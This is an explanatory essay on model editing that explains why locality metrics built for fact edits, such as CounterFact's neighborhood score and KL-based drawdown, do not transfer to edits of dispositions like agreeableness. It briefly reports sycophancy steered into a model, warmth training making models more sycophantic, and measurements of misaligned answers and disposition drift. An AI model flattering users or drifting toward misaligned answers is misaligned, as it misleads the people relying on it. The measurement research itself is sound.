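# Why fact-editing locality metrics do not carry over to edits of language model dispositions

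## Facts, dispositions and the idea of a local edit

Model editing is the practice of changing one particular thing about a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behavior alone. A language model is a neural network that takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software builds an answer by picking one token after another. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights. The facts a model learns in training do not update afterward, so some go out of date. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before the 2026 Winter Olympics, whose training data could not include the final medal tally. Retraining a large model for each correction would cost far too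 much, so researchers look for cheaper and more precise changes.

An edit has to change its target and leave everything else as it was. The second requirement is called locality, or specificity. Fact-editing benchmarks test it with questions about nearby but distinct facts, as CounterFact does with its neighborhood score. Developers also want to edit a model's dispositions, such as how agreeable it is or which moral values its answers favor. The editing methods transfer to dispositions fairly easily, but the locality tests do not, and the problem starts with the difference between a fact and a disposition.

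### Five ways to change a model

The most targeted approach changes weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table. When the model processes "Space Needle", the layer receives one pattern of numbers, the key, and returns another, the value, which the model uses to retrieve properties of the tower. The original model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". ROME computes a new value that makes "Paris" the likely completion, then changes the layer's weights so that the key retrieves this value, with as little disturbance as possible to the other entries.

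Fine-tuning is less targeted because it continues training the model on examples of the wanted behavior, and the training procedure determines where the model changes. In a variant called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, a system that leaves the original model unchanged and stores edits in a separate memory. For each input, a classifier estimates the probability that the input concerns a stored edit. If the probability is 0.5 or higher, a second, smaller model receives the edit along with the input and answers. Otherwise, the original model answers as it did before.

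Instructions or examples in the prompt can also edit a fact without changing the model's weights. To update a model on the newest iPhone, Wang, Jiang and colleagues put the new fact into the prompt, along with a paraphrase of it and a neighboring fact that should stay the same, such as the name of the newest iPad. An earlier system that learned to select examples for edit success alone tended to drop the neighboring facts, which help keep the model's other answers unchanged. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues added penalties for altering neighboring facts, the share that stayed the same on one small model rose from 41.0% to 63.4%.

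Finally, steering vectors act on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds a vector by collecting many questions, pairing each with an answer that shows a behavior and an answer that shows its opposite, and averaging the difference in activations across the pairs. Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the behavior, and subtracting it weakens the behavior. The paper tests this on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Given the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal, the model called this a great idea with the vector added and recommended a balanced diet with it subtracted.

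### Scope and locality

Fact editing represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object with a new one, o*. A single triple is relevant to many inputs, since people can ask for the same fact in many ways and other facts follow from it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects.

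Mitchell and colleagues' main example is an edit from 2022: "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson." A rephrasing of the question is plainly in scope. So are "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", whose answer is a country rather than a name, and the true-or-false item "Theresa May is the UK PM", which should come out false. They call the last two hard in-scope inputs because the model must reason from the edit to reach the answer.

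A hard out-of-scope input closely resembles the edit but is unrelated to it. For an edit about the British prime minister, "Who is the president of the USA?" would be one. It has the same form and asks about a similar office, but it concerns a different fact. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), gives the reverse example, in which an edit about the American president should not affect answers about the British prime minister. In the test set that Mitchell and colleagues built, an edit to the class of the ship USS Lawrence comes with a question about the class of the USS Sumner. They found such questions automatically by picking ones whose numerical representations lay close to that of the edited question.

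With the scope in hand, the locality requirement takes one line. Write f_base for the original model, f_e for the edited one and S for the edit scope:

$$f_e(x) = f_{base}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \notin S$$

Locality metrics compare the edited model's outputs with the original model's, whether or not the original was correct. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on long sequences of edits, for example, measures locality by counting matching tokens in the two models' outputs. If the original model placed Mount Whillans, an Antarctic peak, in Europe, a perfectly local edit about the prime minister would preserve the mistake.

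Nobody can check the requirement on every input outside the scope, because there are practically infinitely many. Researchers instead fix a sample of these inputs in advance and measure agreement between the edited and original models on it, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain. Mitchell and colleagues report the complement, drawdown, which for short answers is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the two models disagree. The choice of sample has a large effect. With ten edits at once, ordinary fine-tuning had a drawdown of 0.054 on randomly drawn out-of-scope questions and 0.109 on the harder benchmark with near misses. SERAC's drawdown rose from 0.009 to 0.028.

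Edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied 10,000 edits to a model one after another and found that two established weight-editing methods broke down after about 2,000. The model got worse at classifying the sentiment of sentences, a skill none of the edits targeted. A test on neighboring facts would be unlikely to detect that decline.

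Scope also needs a definition from outside the edit because an edit request contains little more than a target sentence. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, point out that infinitely many models could produce that sentence and still differ on every question the request leaves out. The quirks of the editing method determine which of these models it produces. They examined MEMIT, a successor of ROME that writes many facts at once. The edited models wrongly gave the new object in 70% to 75% of cases when asked about a different property of the edited subject, and in 18% to 21% when asked about the edited property of a different subject. An example of the first error would be a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris that also answers "Paris" when asked for the building's architect.

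We can call those answers errors because a tower's architect does not depend on the city it stands in, a fact about the world that the edit request does not state. For factual edits, then, a researcher can look up or work out the boundary of the scope, even if the editing method ignores it. The definition by Mitchell and colleagues relies on this when it uses the words "true label", and it lacks that basis where no true label exists.

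### Measuring a disposition

A disposition is a tendency, also called a propensity or a trait in the literature. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system tends to do, its propensities, from what it can do, its capabilities. The battery covers 28 propensities, including agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" factors psychologists use to describe human personality. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

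To measure such a thing one needs prompts, answers and a score. Let P be a collection of prompts and s(x, y) a score for how strongly the answer y to prompt x expresses the disposition. The disposition of a model f is then the expected score:

$$D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x, y)\,]$$

The inner average accounts for sampling. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while near zero it almost always picks the most likely token.

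The score usually comes from an LLM judge, a second language model that rates each answer according to a scoring instruction. A test of playfulness in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses 100 prompts, with five answers to each sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and a judge rates the trait on a five-point scale. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measure 24 traits, including agreeableness, using at least 100 test questions per trait at a temperature of 1.0. Their judge first discards answers that give no evidence about the trait, then rates the rest from 0 to 100. Some studies use yes-or-no questionnaires instead of a judge, as *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) does, and the score is the share of answers that match the trait.

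Testing an edit to a fact takes much less evidence than testing an edit to a disposition. In one of the tests that Meng and colleagues ran on ROME, each record consists of a factual statement, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact, and the model's most likely answer to each is either right or wrong. But a single agreeable reply is almost no evidence of whether a model is agreeable.

The average is also noisier than a right-or-wrong check. Kaplan asks whether a study that reports a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% in a model's rate of misaligned answers has found a change at all. His remedy includes a null test, which compares two independent batches of answers from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. In his experiments, most of the noise came from the model's own variability rather than from the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

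A judge's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions, which the benchmark *JudgeSense* (2026) measures, and it may change even when the wording stays the same. Hunter and colleagues had a second judge re-score 1,200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.92 overall, though it was as low as 0.69 for individual traits. They compared the judge with human raters only in spot checks. Some validation figures look higher, but they are often for an easier task. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a judge agreed with two human raters on 90.2% and 86.0% of answers. That judge was grading factual questions and was given the correct answers, whereas a judge of agreeableness has no correct answer to compare against.

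The concept of agreeableness also doesn't determine which prompts belong in the collection P, or how many of each kind. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects to averaged scores because they depend on the mix of situations. It proposes instead to estimate a model's position on a scale from tasks that each tolerate a certain range of the trait. In one example, a reckless chooser and an overcautious one both do badly when choosing between a sure $10 and various gambles. This approach makes the score somewhat less arbitrary, but it requires tasks for which success can be defined.

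D also depends on how the model is run, so strictly it describes a model in a given configuration. Kaplan took a model that can reason in writing before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

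### What "unchanged" means for sampled answers

Sampling also complicates the locality requirement. If a model is equally likely to answer a question "yes" or "no", two sampled answers will disagree half the time, so a test that compares single answers would give a drawdown of 0.5 even for an unedited model. The requirement has to be that the original and edited models assign the same probabilities to answers.

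The usual yardstick for that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to answers that p makes likely. If an edit moves the even split above to 90% "yes" and 10% "no", the divergence from the original to the edited model is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. In the other direction it is about 0.37, so the order matters. ROME already uses a KL term. While searching for the value that will make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. Mitchell and colleagues switched from exact matches to KL divergence for drawdown when they edited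 a chatbot's opinions, because questions about opinions have no single correct answer.

KL divergence measures how much an edit changed the model's output distribution on a given prompt, whether or not the change was wanted. Someone still has to decide on which prompts the distribution should have stayed the same.

### A more agreeable model

A developer who wants an assistant to be more agreeable might add an instruction to the prompt, fine-tune the model on friendly answers, or apply a steering vector. The developer samples answers before and after the change, a judge scores them for agreeableness, and the average score rises. So far, this resembles a successful fact edit.

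After the edit, a user who wants comments on a short story should presumably get a kinder reply than before. A user who wants 40 miles in kilometers should get the same number, perhaps with a pleasant word in front of it, but a test that demands identical outputs would count that word as damage. The right change is less clear for the user who proposes to live on dessert. Going along with the plan is agreeable in the everyday sense, but it is also what Panickssery and colleagues scored as sycophancy. The title of the 2025 study on warm and empathetic models reports that training for warmth made models less reliable and more sycophantic, which could be a side effect of the edit or part of the intended change. A user who asks for help with something dangerous should get a refusal, even though that is about the least agreeable response an assistant can give, but its tone might become gentler.

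In the prime minister example, we could decide whether each answer should change by asking whether the correct answer would be different if the new fact were true. No similar test works for the four users. Almost any output of the model could be more or less agreeable, and no output has a correct label that the edit either changes or preserves, so it is unclear which outputs the edit should leave unchanged.

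## How CounterFact scores the locality of a fact edit

After an edit to a fact, a researcher can look up which other answers should stay the same, and CounterFact scores whether they do. Meng and colleagues built the benchmark in 2022 to test ROME, and papers from late 2026 still use it.

### How the benchmark builds a neighborhood

CounterFact contains 21,919 records, and each describes one edit. A record begins with a true fact triple, such as (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara), and replaces the object with one from another fact with the same relation, here Glasgow. The edits are deliberately false because a false statement starts out with a low probability. If the model gives it a higher probability than the true statement after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

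Meng and colleagues found neighbors by querying Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, for other subjects with the same relation and original object. For this record, those are other organizations headquartered in Ankara. They inserted the names into sentence templates for the relation and sampled ten of the resulting prompts, among them "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in" and one about the Turkish Red Crescent. An edit that moves the university to Glasgow should not change where the model places these organizations.

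Write o for the original object, o* for the new one, and s_n for a neighboring subject. If P_e is the probability that the edited model assigns, a neighborhood prompt passes when

$$P_e(o \mid s_n, r) > P_e(o^* \mid s_n, r)$$

The neighborhood score is the share of neighborhood prompts that pass. To test whether the edit worked, the benchmark compares the same two objects for the edited subject, and the new object must be more probable. A good edit therefore makes Glasgow more probable than Ankara for Gazi University but keeps Ankara more probable for the Red Crescent. Each record also has two paraphrases of the edited statement, which pass when the new object is more probable. The benchmark combines the three shares into one score with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low.

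### One prompt, worked through

In one edit, Meng and colleagues tried to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Robert Millikan was also a physicist, so "Robert Millikan's area of work is" can serve as a neighborhood prompt. However, GPT-2 XL described Millikan as an astronomer even before the edit.

The probabilities in this table are invented. They show how the Millikan prompt would score after five different edits to Curie.

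| Model | astronomy | physics | medicine | biology | Neighborhood prompt | Top answer same as before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | passes | – |
| No leak | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | passes | yes |
| Slight leak | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | fails | yes |
| Strong leak | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | fails | no |
| Shift to biology | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | passes | no |
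| Accidental correction | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | passes | no |

CounterFact compares only the physics and medicine columns. It detects the slight leak, which checking only the model's most likely answer would miss. But it also passes the edit that made the model call Millikan a biologist, because physics is still slightly more probable than medicine.

The Curie edit leaked strongly with two methods that train a separate network to predict weight changes. Both produced text that gave Millikan's field as medicine. The model that Meng and colleagues edited with ROME still placed him in astronomy.

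### The results from 2022

On 7,500 records, unedited GPT-2 XL had a neighborhood score of 78.1, so it failed to rank the true object above the edit's new object for more than a fifth of the prompts. Editing with ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points, to 75.4. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement lowered it to 40.4. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, kept it at 70.3 but often failed on paraphrases of the edited fact.

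GPT-J, a model about four times as large, scored 83.0 before editing. Fine-tuning reduced its score to 10.3, while ROME kept it at 78.9. The fine-tuned GPT-J did so well on the edited facts and their paraphrases that it would have ranked near the top of a benchmark that tested only whether the edit had worked. But it also preferred the new object for nearly nine in ten neighbors, and its text became repetitive.

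These models are small and old now, and the numbers are mainly of historical interest. They do show that the score can separate editing methods that look equally successful on the edited fact. However, the score often depended on small differences in probability. On neighborhood prompts, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object on average only 5 percentage points more probability than the new one.

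### Why random facts showed almost no damage

Before CounterFact, researchers commonly tested edits on zsRE, a set of factual questions. Its locality test pairs each edit with a random question from the same dataset. For example, an edit to the year an army commissioned the Panzer 58 tank comes with a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these unrelated questions correctly. After editing, accuracy was between 23.2% and 24.9% for every method that Meng and colleagues tried. Fine-tuning lowered the score by one point on this test and by almost 38 points on CounterFact.

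Part of the explanation is that the model got three quarters of the questions wrong to begin with, and a wrong answer cannot become more wrong. The other part has to do with where an edit does its damage. ROME changes a layer's weights W so that the key for the edited subject, k*, retrieves a new value, v*. From the formula for the update, we can work out how far the layer's output moves for any other key k:

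$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

Here Ŵ stands for the edited weights, and C is a matrix that summarizes how keys vary across a large sample of Wikipedia text. The fraction measures how much k resembles k*. It equals 1 for the edited key, which gets the full change, and is close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. An edit to a fact about a Swiss tank should hardly affect the answer to a question about an Australian strike, but an edit to a fact about one physicist may well affect answers about another. Meng and colleagues chose neighbors with a shared relation and object because they expected them to lie close to the edited subject inside the model.

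Random questions become more informative after many edits. *HoReN* reports locality on zsRE after 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight model. ROME, which was designed for single edits, kept 3% agreement with the original model, while two newer weight-editing methods kept 74% and 54%. *HoReN* still treats zsRE as the easy case, because its unrelated questions have so little to do with the edits. The paper's harder test uses questions about the edited subject, with relations close to the edited one.

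### Two references for "unchanged"

Locality tests compare an edited model with either the true answer or the model's own output before the edit. CounterFact uses the true answer. The Millikan prompt passes if the edited model gives "physics" a higher probability than "medicine", regardless of what the model would have written before the edit. But when Meng and colleagues discuss sample texts in the CounterFact paper, they compare them with the model's earlier output. They credit ROME with leaving Millikan's field unchanged, even though the model had given that field as astronomy rather than physics.

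*HoReN* and EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for running and testing editing methods, compute locality from the model's output before the edit. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu et al., November 2026) also describes locality as preserving the original output.

An unedited model scores 100% by definition when compared with its own earlier output. GPT-2 XL, scored against the truth before any edit, gets only 78.1 on CounterFact and 24.2 on zsRE, so an editing method's score on this measure means little without the unedited model's score. The accidental correction in the table passes CounterFact's test because it keeps physics ahead of medicine, but it would count as damage in a comparison with the earlier output.

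Even specialists can confuse preservation with accuracy. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines specificity on zsRE as the preservation of the model's original predictions, but lists scores between 24.7 and 32.0 for three unedited models. An unedited model always preserves its own predictions, so these scores must measure accuracy against the dataset's answers.

Confusing the true answer with the model's answer before the edit does limited harm for facts, because the two agree wherever the model was right. Neither kind of reference works for an edit to a disposition. When an assistant edited to be more agreeable comments on a user's short story, there is no true comment to compare with. The assistant's comment from before the edit is available, but the developer made the edit to change comments like that, so a perfect match would mean that the edit had failed.

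The model's output from before the edit could still serve as a reference in cases where agreeableness should make no difference, but we can't use it to identify those cases. With the Curie edit, we know the answer about Millikan should stay the same because his field does not depend on hers. We have no comparable facts for deciding which outputs should stay the same after an edit to agreeableness.

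### Six assumptions behind the score

The neighborhood score works for facts because several things are true of them that might easily go unnoticed. These are the assumptions it makes:

1. *There is a named rival answer.* If the Curie edit leaks, the leak should appear as "medicine", so it is enough to compare that word with "physics". An edit for agreeableness does not insert any particular word.

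2. *There is a reference answer that should hold.* For CounterFact this is the true object, and for EasyEdit it is whatever the model answered before.

3. *There is a set of prompts that the edit should not touch.* CounterFact can fill this set automatically from Wikidata, since a change to one physicist's career leaves the careers of other physicists alone.

4. *Nearness means having a similar subject.* CounterFact looks for damage among subjects that share a relation and an object with the edited one. A disposition has no subject in this sense. Flattery might be a neighbor of agreeableness, or politeness, or a reluctance to refuse requests, but no database lists them.

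5. *Token probabilities can stand in for behavior.* CounterFact's locality test looks only at what comes directly after a short prompt. Longer texts can go wrong in other ways. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, one fine-tuned model wrote about the island as if it were a university campus. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and note that it is easier to spot by reading than to measure. A ROME edit to a fact can also have side effects on a model's general behavior, which a comparison of two objects would not detect.

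6. *Each prompt gives a pass or a fail.* The Millikan prompt has one outcome, and the score simply counts outcomes. Agreeableness comes in degrees, and one sampled answer is weak evidence of it.

The format has nevertheless spread beyond facts. CounterMoral, a benchmark for edits to moral judgments, reuses the name "neighborhood score" for a different measure, in which lower is better.

### Facts are not discrete either

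A skeptic could object that this exaggerates the difference between facts and dispositions. Facts are also connected, so editing one has consequences for others, and ten prompts about similar subjects cannot cover those consequences. Later research on fact editing provides considerable support for this objection.

Damage from an edit can depend on what else the prompt mentions. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then turned to Barack Obama's birthplace, the edited model answered "Rome". CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so they cannot reveal this kind of damage.

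Their benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore places the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. For example, a prompt about Montesquieu's native language follows the false claim that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. On GPT-2 XL, this change lowered ROME's neighborhood score from 0.76 to 0.14. Some of the drop comes from the prompt itself, since a model tends to repeat words from its prompt. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.78 to 0.52, but ROME's fell more than twice as much. Constrained fine-tuning scored below ROME on the original benchmark but above it on CounterFact+, at 0.38.

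Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models over the whole vocabulary. This measure would detect the shift to biology in the invented Millikan example. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the added sentence made the average divergence about 22 times as large.

CounterFact's neighborhood also leaves out other facts about the edited subject. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test the consequences of an edit in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024). If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Prince should become that man's brother too, and the founder of Paisley Park Records should gain the same brother, because Prince founded the label. The edit should not change who Prince's mother is or that Tyka Nelson is his sister. The benchmark has six kinds of test, four for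 facts that should follow from the edit and two for facts that should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues scored only questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit, so the true answer and the model's earlier output were the same. Even so, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME kept only 37.6% of the other facts about the edited subject on average, and 18.5% for popular subjects. ROME's update formula suggests that this happens because ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone, so a question about Prince's mother reaches the altered entry almost as directly as a question about his brother. Putting the edit into the prompt instead kept between 70% and 78% of such facts on the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA, against 21% to 59% for ROME.

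Fact edits still damage related facts that they should leave unchanged. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, divide the facts around each edit into a set to update and a set to preserve. Across five methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts to update changed correctly, but 64.7% of the facts to preserve went from right to wrong. Damage was more common where the facts to preserve were densely packed inside the model. The method with the most successful updates also did the least damage, so the two rates did not simply trade off.

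So CounterFact's choice of neighbors was too narrow, and nearness involves more than a similar subject. Assumption 4 is doubtful even for facts, and comparing two objects misses a good deal. But researchers in all of these studies can identify damaged outputs because they know the correct ones. Montesquieu's native language was French, for example, whatever a prompt claims about Danielle Darrieux. Cohen and colleagues wrote out which relations depend on which to separate the facts an edit should change from those it should not. Changing a person's mother, for instance, can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. Because facts can be checked against a standard outside the model, Huang and colleagues could even audit their two sets. They found that about 93% of the sampled facts marked for updating and 95% of those marked for preservation belonged there.

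It is not always clear which facts an edit should affect, and Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to decide this automatically. In most cases the problem is scale. A new capital for France clearly leaves the population of Poland unchanged, but there are too many such facts to list. Other cases are unclear in principle. A footballer who joins a team in another country will play in a different league and will probably live somewhere else, though the edit does not strictly imply that he moves. It is also hard to say whether Pierre Curie would still have discovered radium if he had worked in medicine. In these cases facts begin to resemble dispositions, but the unclear cases are closely related to the edited fact, and most of what the model knows is not.

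The method in *Beyond Local Edits* comes closest to what a disposition would require. Liu and colleagues object that existing tests cover only the prompts in a dataset. They add random noise to the numerical representation of an edited prompt, altering the part for the subject, the part for the relation, or the whole. The altered inputs correspond to no actual sentence and have no correct answer. The score is the similarity between the original and edited models' internal states at the last token when both process the same altered input. After a long series of edits to GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit, a recent weight-editing method, the similarity was 67.7 out of 100. On ordinary prompts that are related to the edited fact but have no single right answer, it was 75.6.

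These tests use no rival answer, true answer or verdict on each prompt. They still count every change as damage, which is questionable close to the edit. With very little noise, the altered prompt is almost identical to the edited prompt, so the model should respond to it differently after the edit. The score therefore mixes intended and unintended change. For a fact, a researcher can separate the two by checking actual sentences about the subject. After an edit for agreeableness, almost any prompt could show the same mixture, and there would be no set of correct answers to check against.

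## Sentiment and personality edits confined to one topic

A developer can avoid the question of what a disposition edit should leave alone by limiting the edit to one topic. If the goal is a chatbot that dislikes bananas, rather than one that is disagreeable in general, then prompts about bananas should change and all others are out of scope. Two benchmarks take this approach. ConvSent (2022) edits the sentiment a chatbot expresses about a topic, and PersonalityEdit (2023) edits the personality trait that shows in its opinion of a topic. Both were first tested on models that are now far out of date, so the original scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the data.

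### How ConvSent scores an edit

Mitchell and colleagues introduced ConvSent in the same paper as SERAC. Each edit is a short description such as "Topic: singing in the shower, Sentiment: positive". After the edit, the model should respond favorably to "How do you feel about singing in the shower?" and give the same kind of answer as before to a question about the end of *Game of Thrones*.

The benchmark covers 15,989 topics. Most are names from zsRE, and a language model supplied another 989, such as ghost hunting. For each topic, a large chatbot wrote ten favorable and ten unfavorable opinions. It did not always follow the prompt, so a separate classifier relabeled the opinions by sentiment.

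Mitchell and colleagues counted exact matches to score factual edits, but they could not do this for sentiment edits because opinion questions have no single correct answer. After an edit to make their chatbot dislike bananas, it said in two samples that it didn't like them, once because they were too sweet and once because it was allergic. Both answers express the intended sentiment, but an exact-match test could accept only one of them.

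The score instead depends on how probable the edited model finds the pre-written opinions. Let l⁺ be the average log probability per token of the opinions with the wanted sentiment, and l⁻ the same average for the unwanted ones. The subscripts e and base stand for the edited and original models. Edit success is then a product of two terms:

$$z_{sent} = \sigma(l_e^+ - l_e^-), \qquad z_{topic} = \min\left(1,\ \exp(l_e^+ - l_{base}^+)\right)$$

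$$ES = z_{sent} \cdot z_{topic}$$

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term approaches 1 when the edited model assigns much higher probability to the wanted sentiment than to the unwanted one. The second falls below 1 if the edit makes the wanted opinions less probable than before, as would happen if the model drifted off topic or into gibberish. Suppose l⁺ drops from −2.5 to −3.2 while l⁻ ends up at −6. The wanted sentiment is now clearly more probable, so z_sent is 0.94, but z_topic is only 0.50, so the edit scores 0.47.

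Drawdown is the average KL divergence between the original and edited models on questions about other topics, written O:

$$DD = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O}\; KL\left(p_{base}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_e(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

This comparison needs only the original model and a list of topics that the edit should leave alone, not a correct answer. Four years later, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommended the same kind of comparison for facts in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*. They varied how strongly an editing method protected unrelated knowledge. CounterFact's comparison of two objects moved only between 89.7% and 87.1%, while the KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552. KL divergence, which ConvSent adopted out of necessity, is therefore also the more sensitive measure where correct answers exist.

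### Zero drawdown by routing

On ConvSent, SERAC had an edit success of 0.991 and a drawdown of zero. MEND, which trains a separate network to turn an edit request into weight changes, had a success of 0.494 and a drawdown of 2.149. Mitchell and colleagues also tested retrieve-and-prompt, which finds the relevant edit and puts it in front of the question for the original chatbot to answer. It had a success of 0.506 and a drawdown of zero.

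An unedited model would also have a success of about 0.5. Its z_topic is 1 by definition. If it prefers the favorable opinions on some topic by a margin g, an edit toward positive sentiment scores σ(g) and an edit toward negative sentiment scores σ(−g) = 1 − σ(g), so the two average 0.5 for any g. MEND therefore did no better than no edit on the edited topics, and it damaged the model's behavior elsewhere. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 2.149 means that outputs typical of the original chatbot became, on a geometric average, about a ninth as likely.

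SERAC's drawdown is zero because questions that its classifier does not link to a stored edit go to the original chatbot. The two distributions in the drawdown formula are then identical, so the divergence between them is zero. Drawdown can rise only if the classifier links a question about another topic to a stored edit.

ConvSent gives an edit few chances to affect answers about related topics, because its out-of-scope questions can concern any other topic and Mitchell and colleagues added no near misses. If ten of the other topics were close relatives of bananas, only about one in 1,600 randomly drawn questions would concern one of them. In a fact-checking test from the same paper, SERAC's classifier was right on 99.3% of the easy out-of-scope claims but only 70.6% of the hard ones. ConvSent also leaves out prompts that involve bananas without asking for an opinion of them, such as a request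 for a fruit salad recipe, even though those are where a developer might wonder whether the edit should show.

An edit with no effect also has zero drawdown. This is roughly what happened with retrieve-and-prompt, where the small chatbot received the instruction but still did not favor the wanted sentiment.

Fact editing has the same problem. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits in a row with GRACE, which, like SERAC, keeps its edits outside the original weights. Locality was a perfect 1.000 on all three models, but under realistic testing the edited models gave the new answer for only about 2% of the edits. In the comparison by Liu, Xu and colleagues, WISE had the lowest divergence of ten methods on CounterFact data, at 0.09, but the edited model passed the test for only 18% of the new facts. The unedited model already passed for 7.6% of them.

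Drawdown and success scores therefore mean little without each other. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used ConvSent to test a model that retrieves a stored edit and reasons from it in writing. With Llama 3, their method scored 87.3 after 1,000 edits and 85.2 after 10,000, while AlphaEdit fell from 76.1 to 53.1. Their comparison lists only success scores. If the edits ask for both positive and negative sentiment, these scores are some evidence of locality, because a model that became positive about everything would fail on the negative edits. However, they do not show what happened to unedited topics.

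### From sentiment to personality

In *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced positive and negative sentiment with three of the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). They reasoned that people's personalities often show in the opinions they express. They chose these traits partly because each is easy to recognize in a short opinion and to tell apart from the others.

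The PersonalityEdit benchmark has 2,000 topics, one of which is the band Coldplay. When asked for its opinion of the band, a model might say in one sample that it is a huge fan and in another that it likes the band's music but not its songs. An edit toward neuroticism should make its answers consistent, for instance by having it say that the hype around Coldplay is a little overwhelming. As in ConvSent, only the edited topic is in scope, so answers about all other topics should stay the same.

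Mao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the example opinions. They worried that the traits would be reduced to positive and negative sentiment, so they had GPT-4 express narrower facets of each trait, such as anxiety or depression for neuroticism. In the extraverted opinion about the French town of Arras, GPT-4 recommends a visit for the history and culture. In the neurotic one, it says that the town may be beautiful but that beautiful places don't always bring happiness.

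Mao and colleagues took edit success and drawdown from ConvSent, both computed from the probabilities of pre-written text. They then added measures for text that the edited model writes itself. One is trait accuracy, the share of answers about the edited topic in which a trained classifier recognizes the wanted trait. These are their results for the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2:

| Method | Edit success, pre-written text | Drawdown, pre-written text | Trait accuracy, generated text |
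|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 51.74 | 0.22 | no fluent text |
| MEND | 48.61 | 0.79 | 29.8% |
| In-context editing | 45.75 | 14.11 | 72.0% |
| Prompting | 35.33 | 23.83 | 68.5% |

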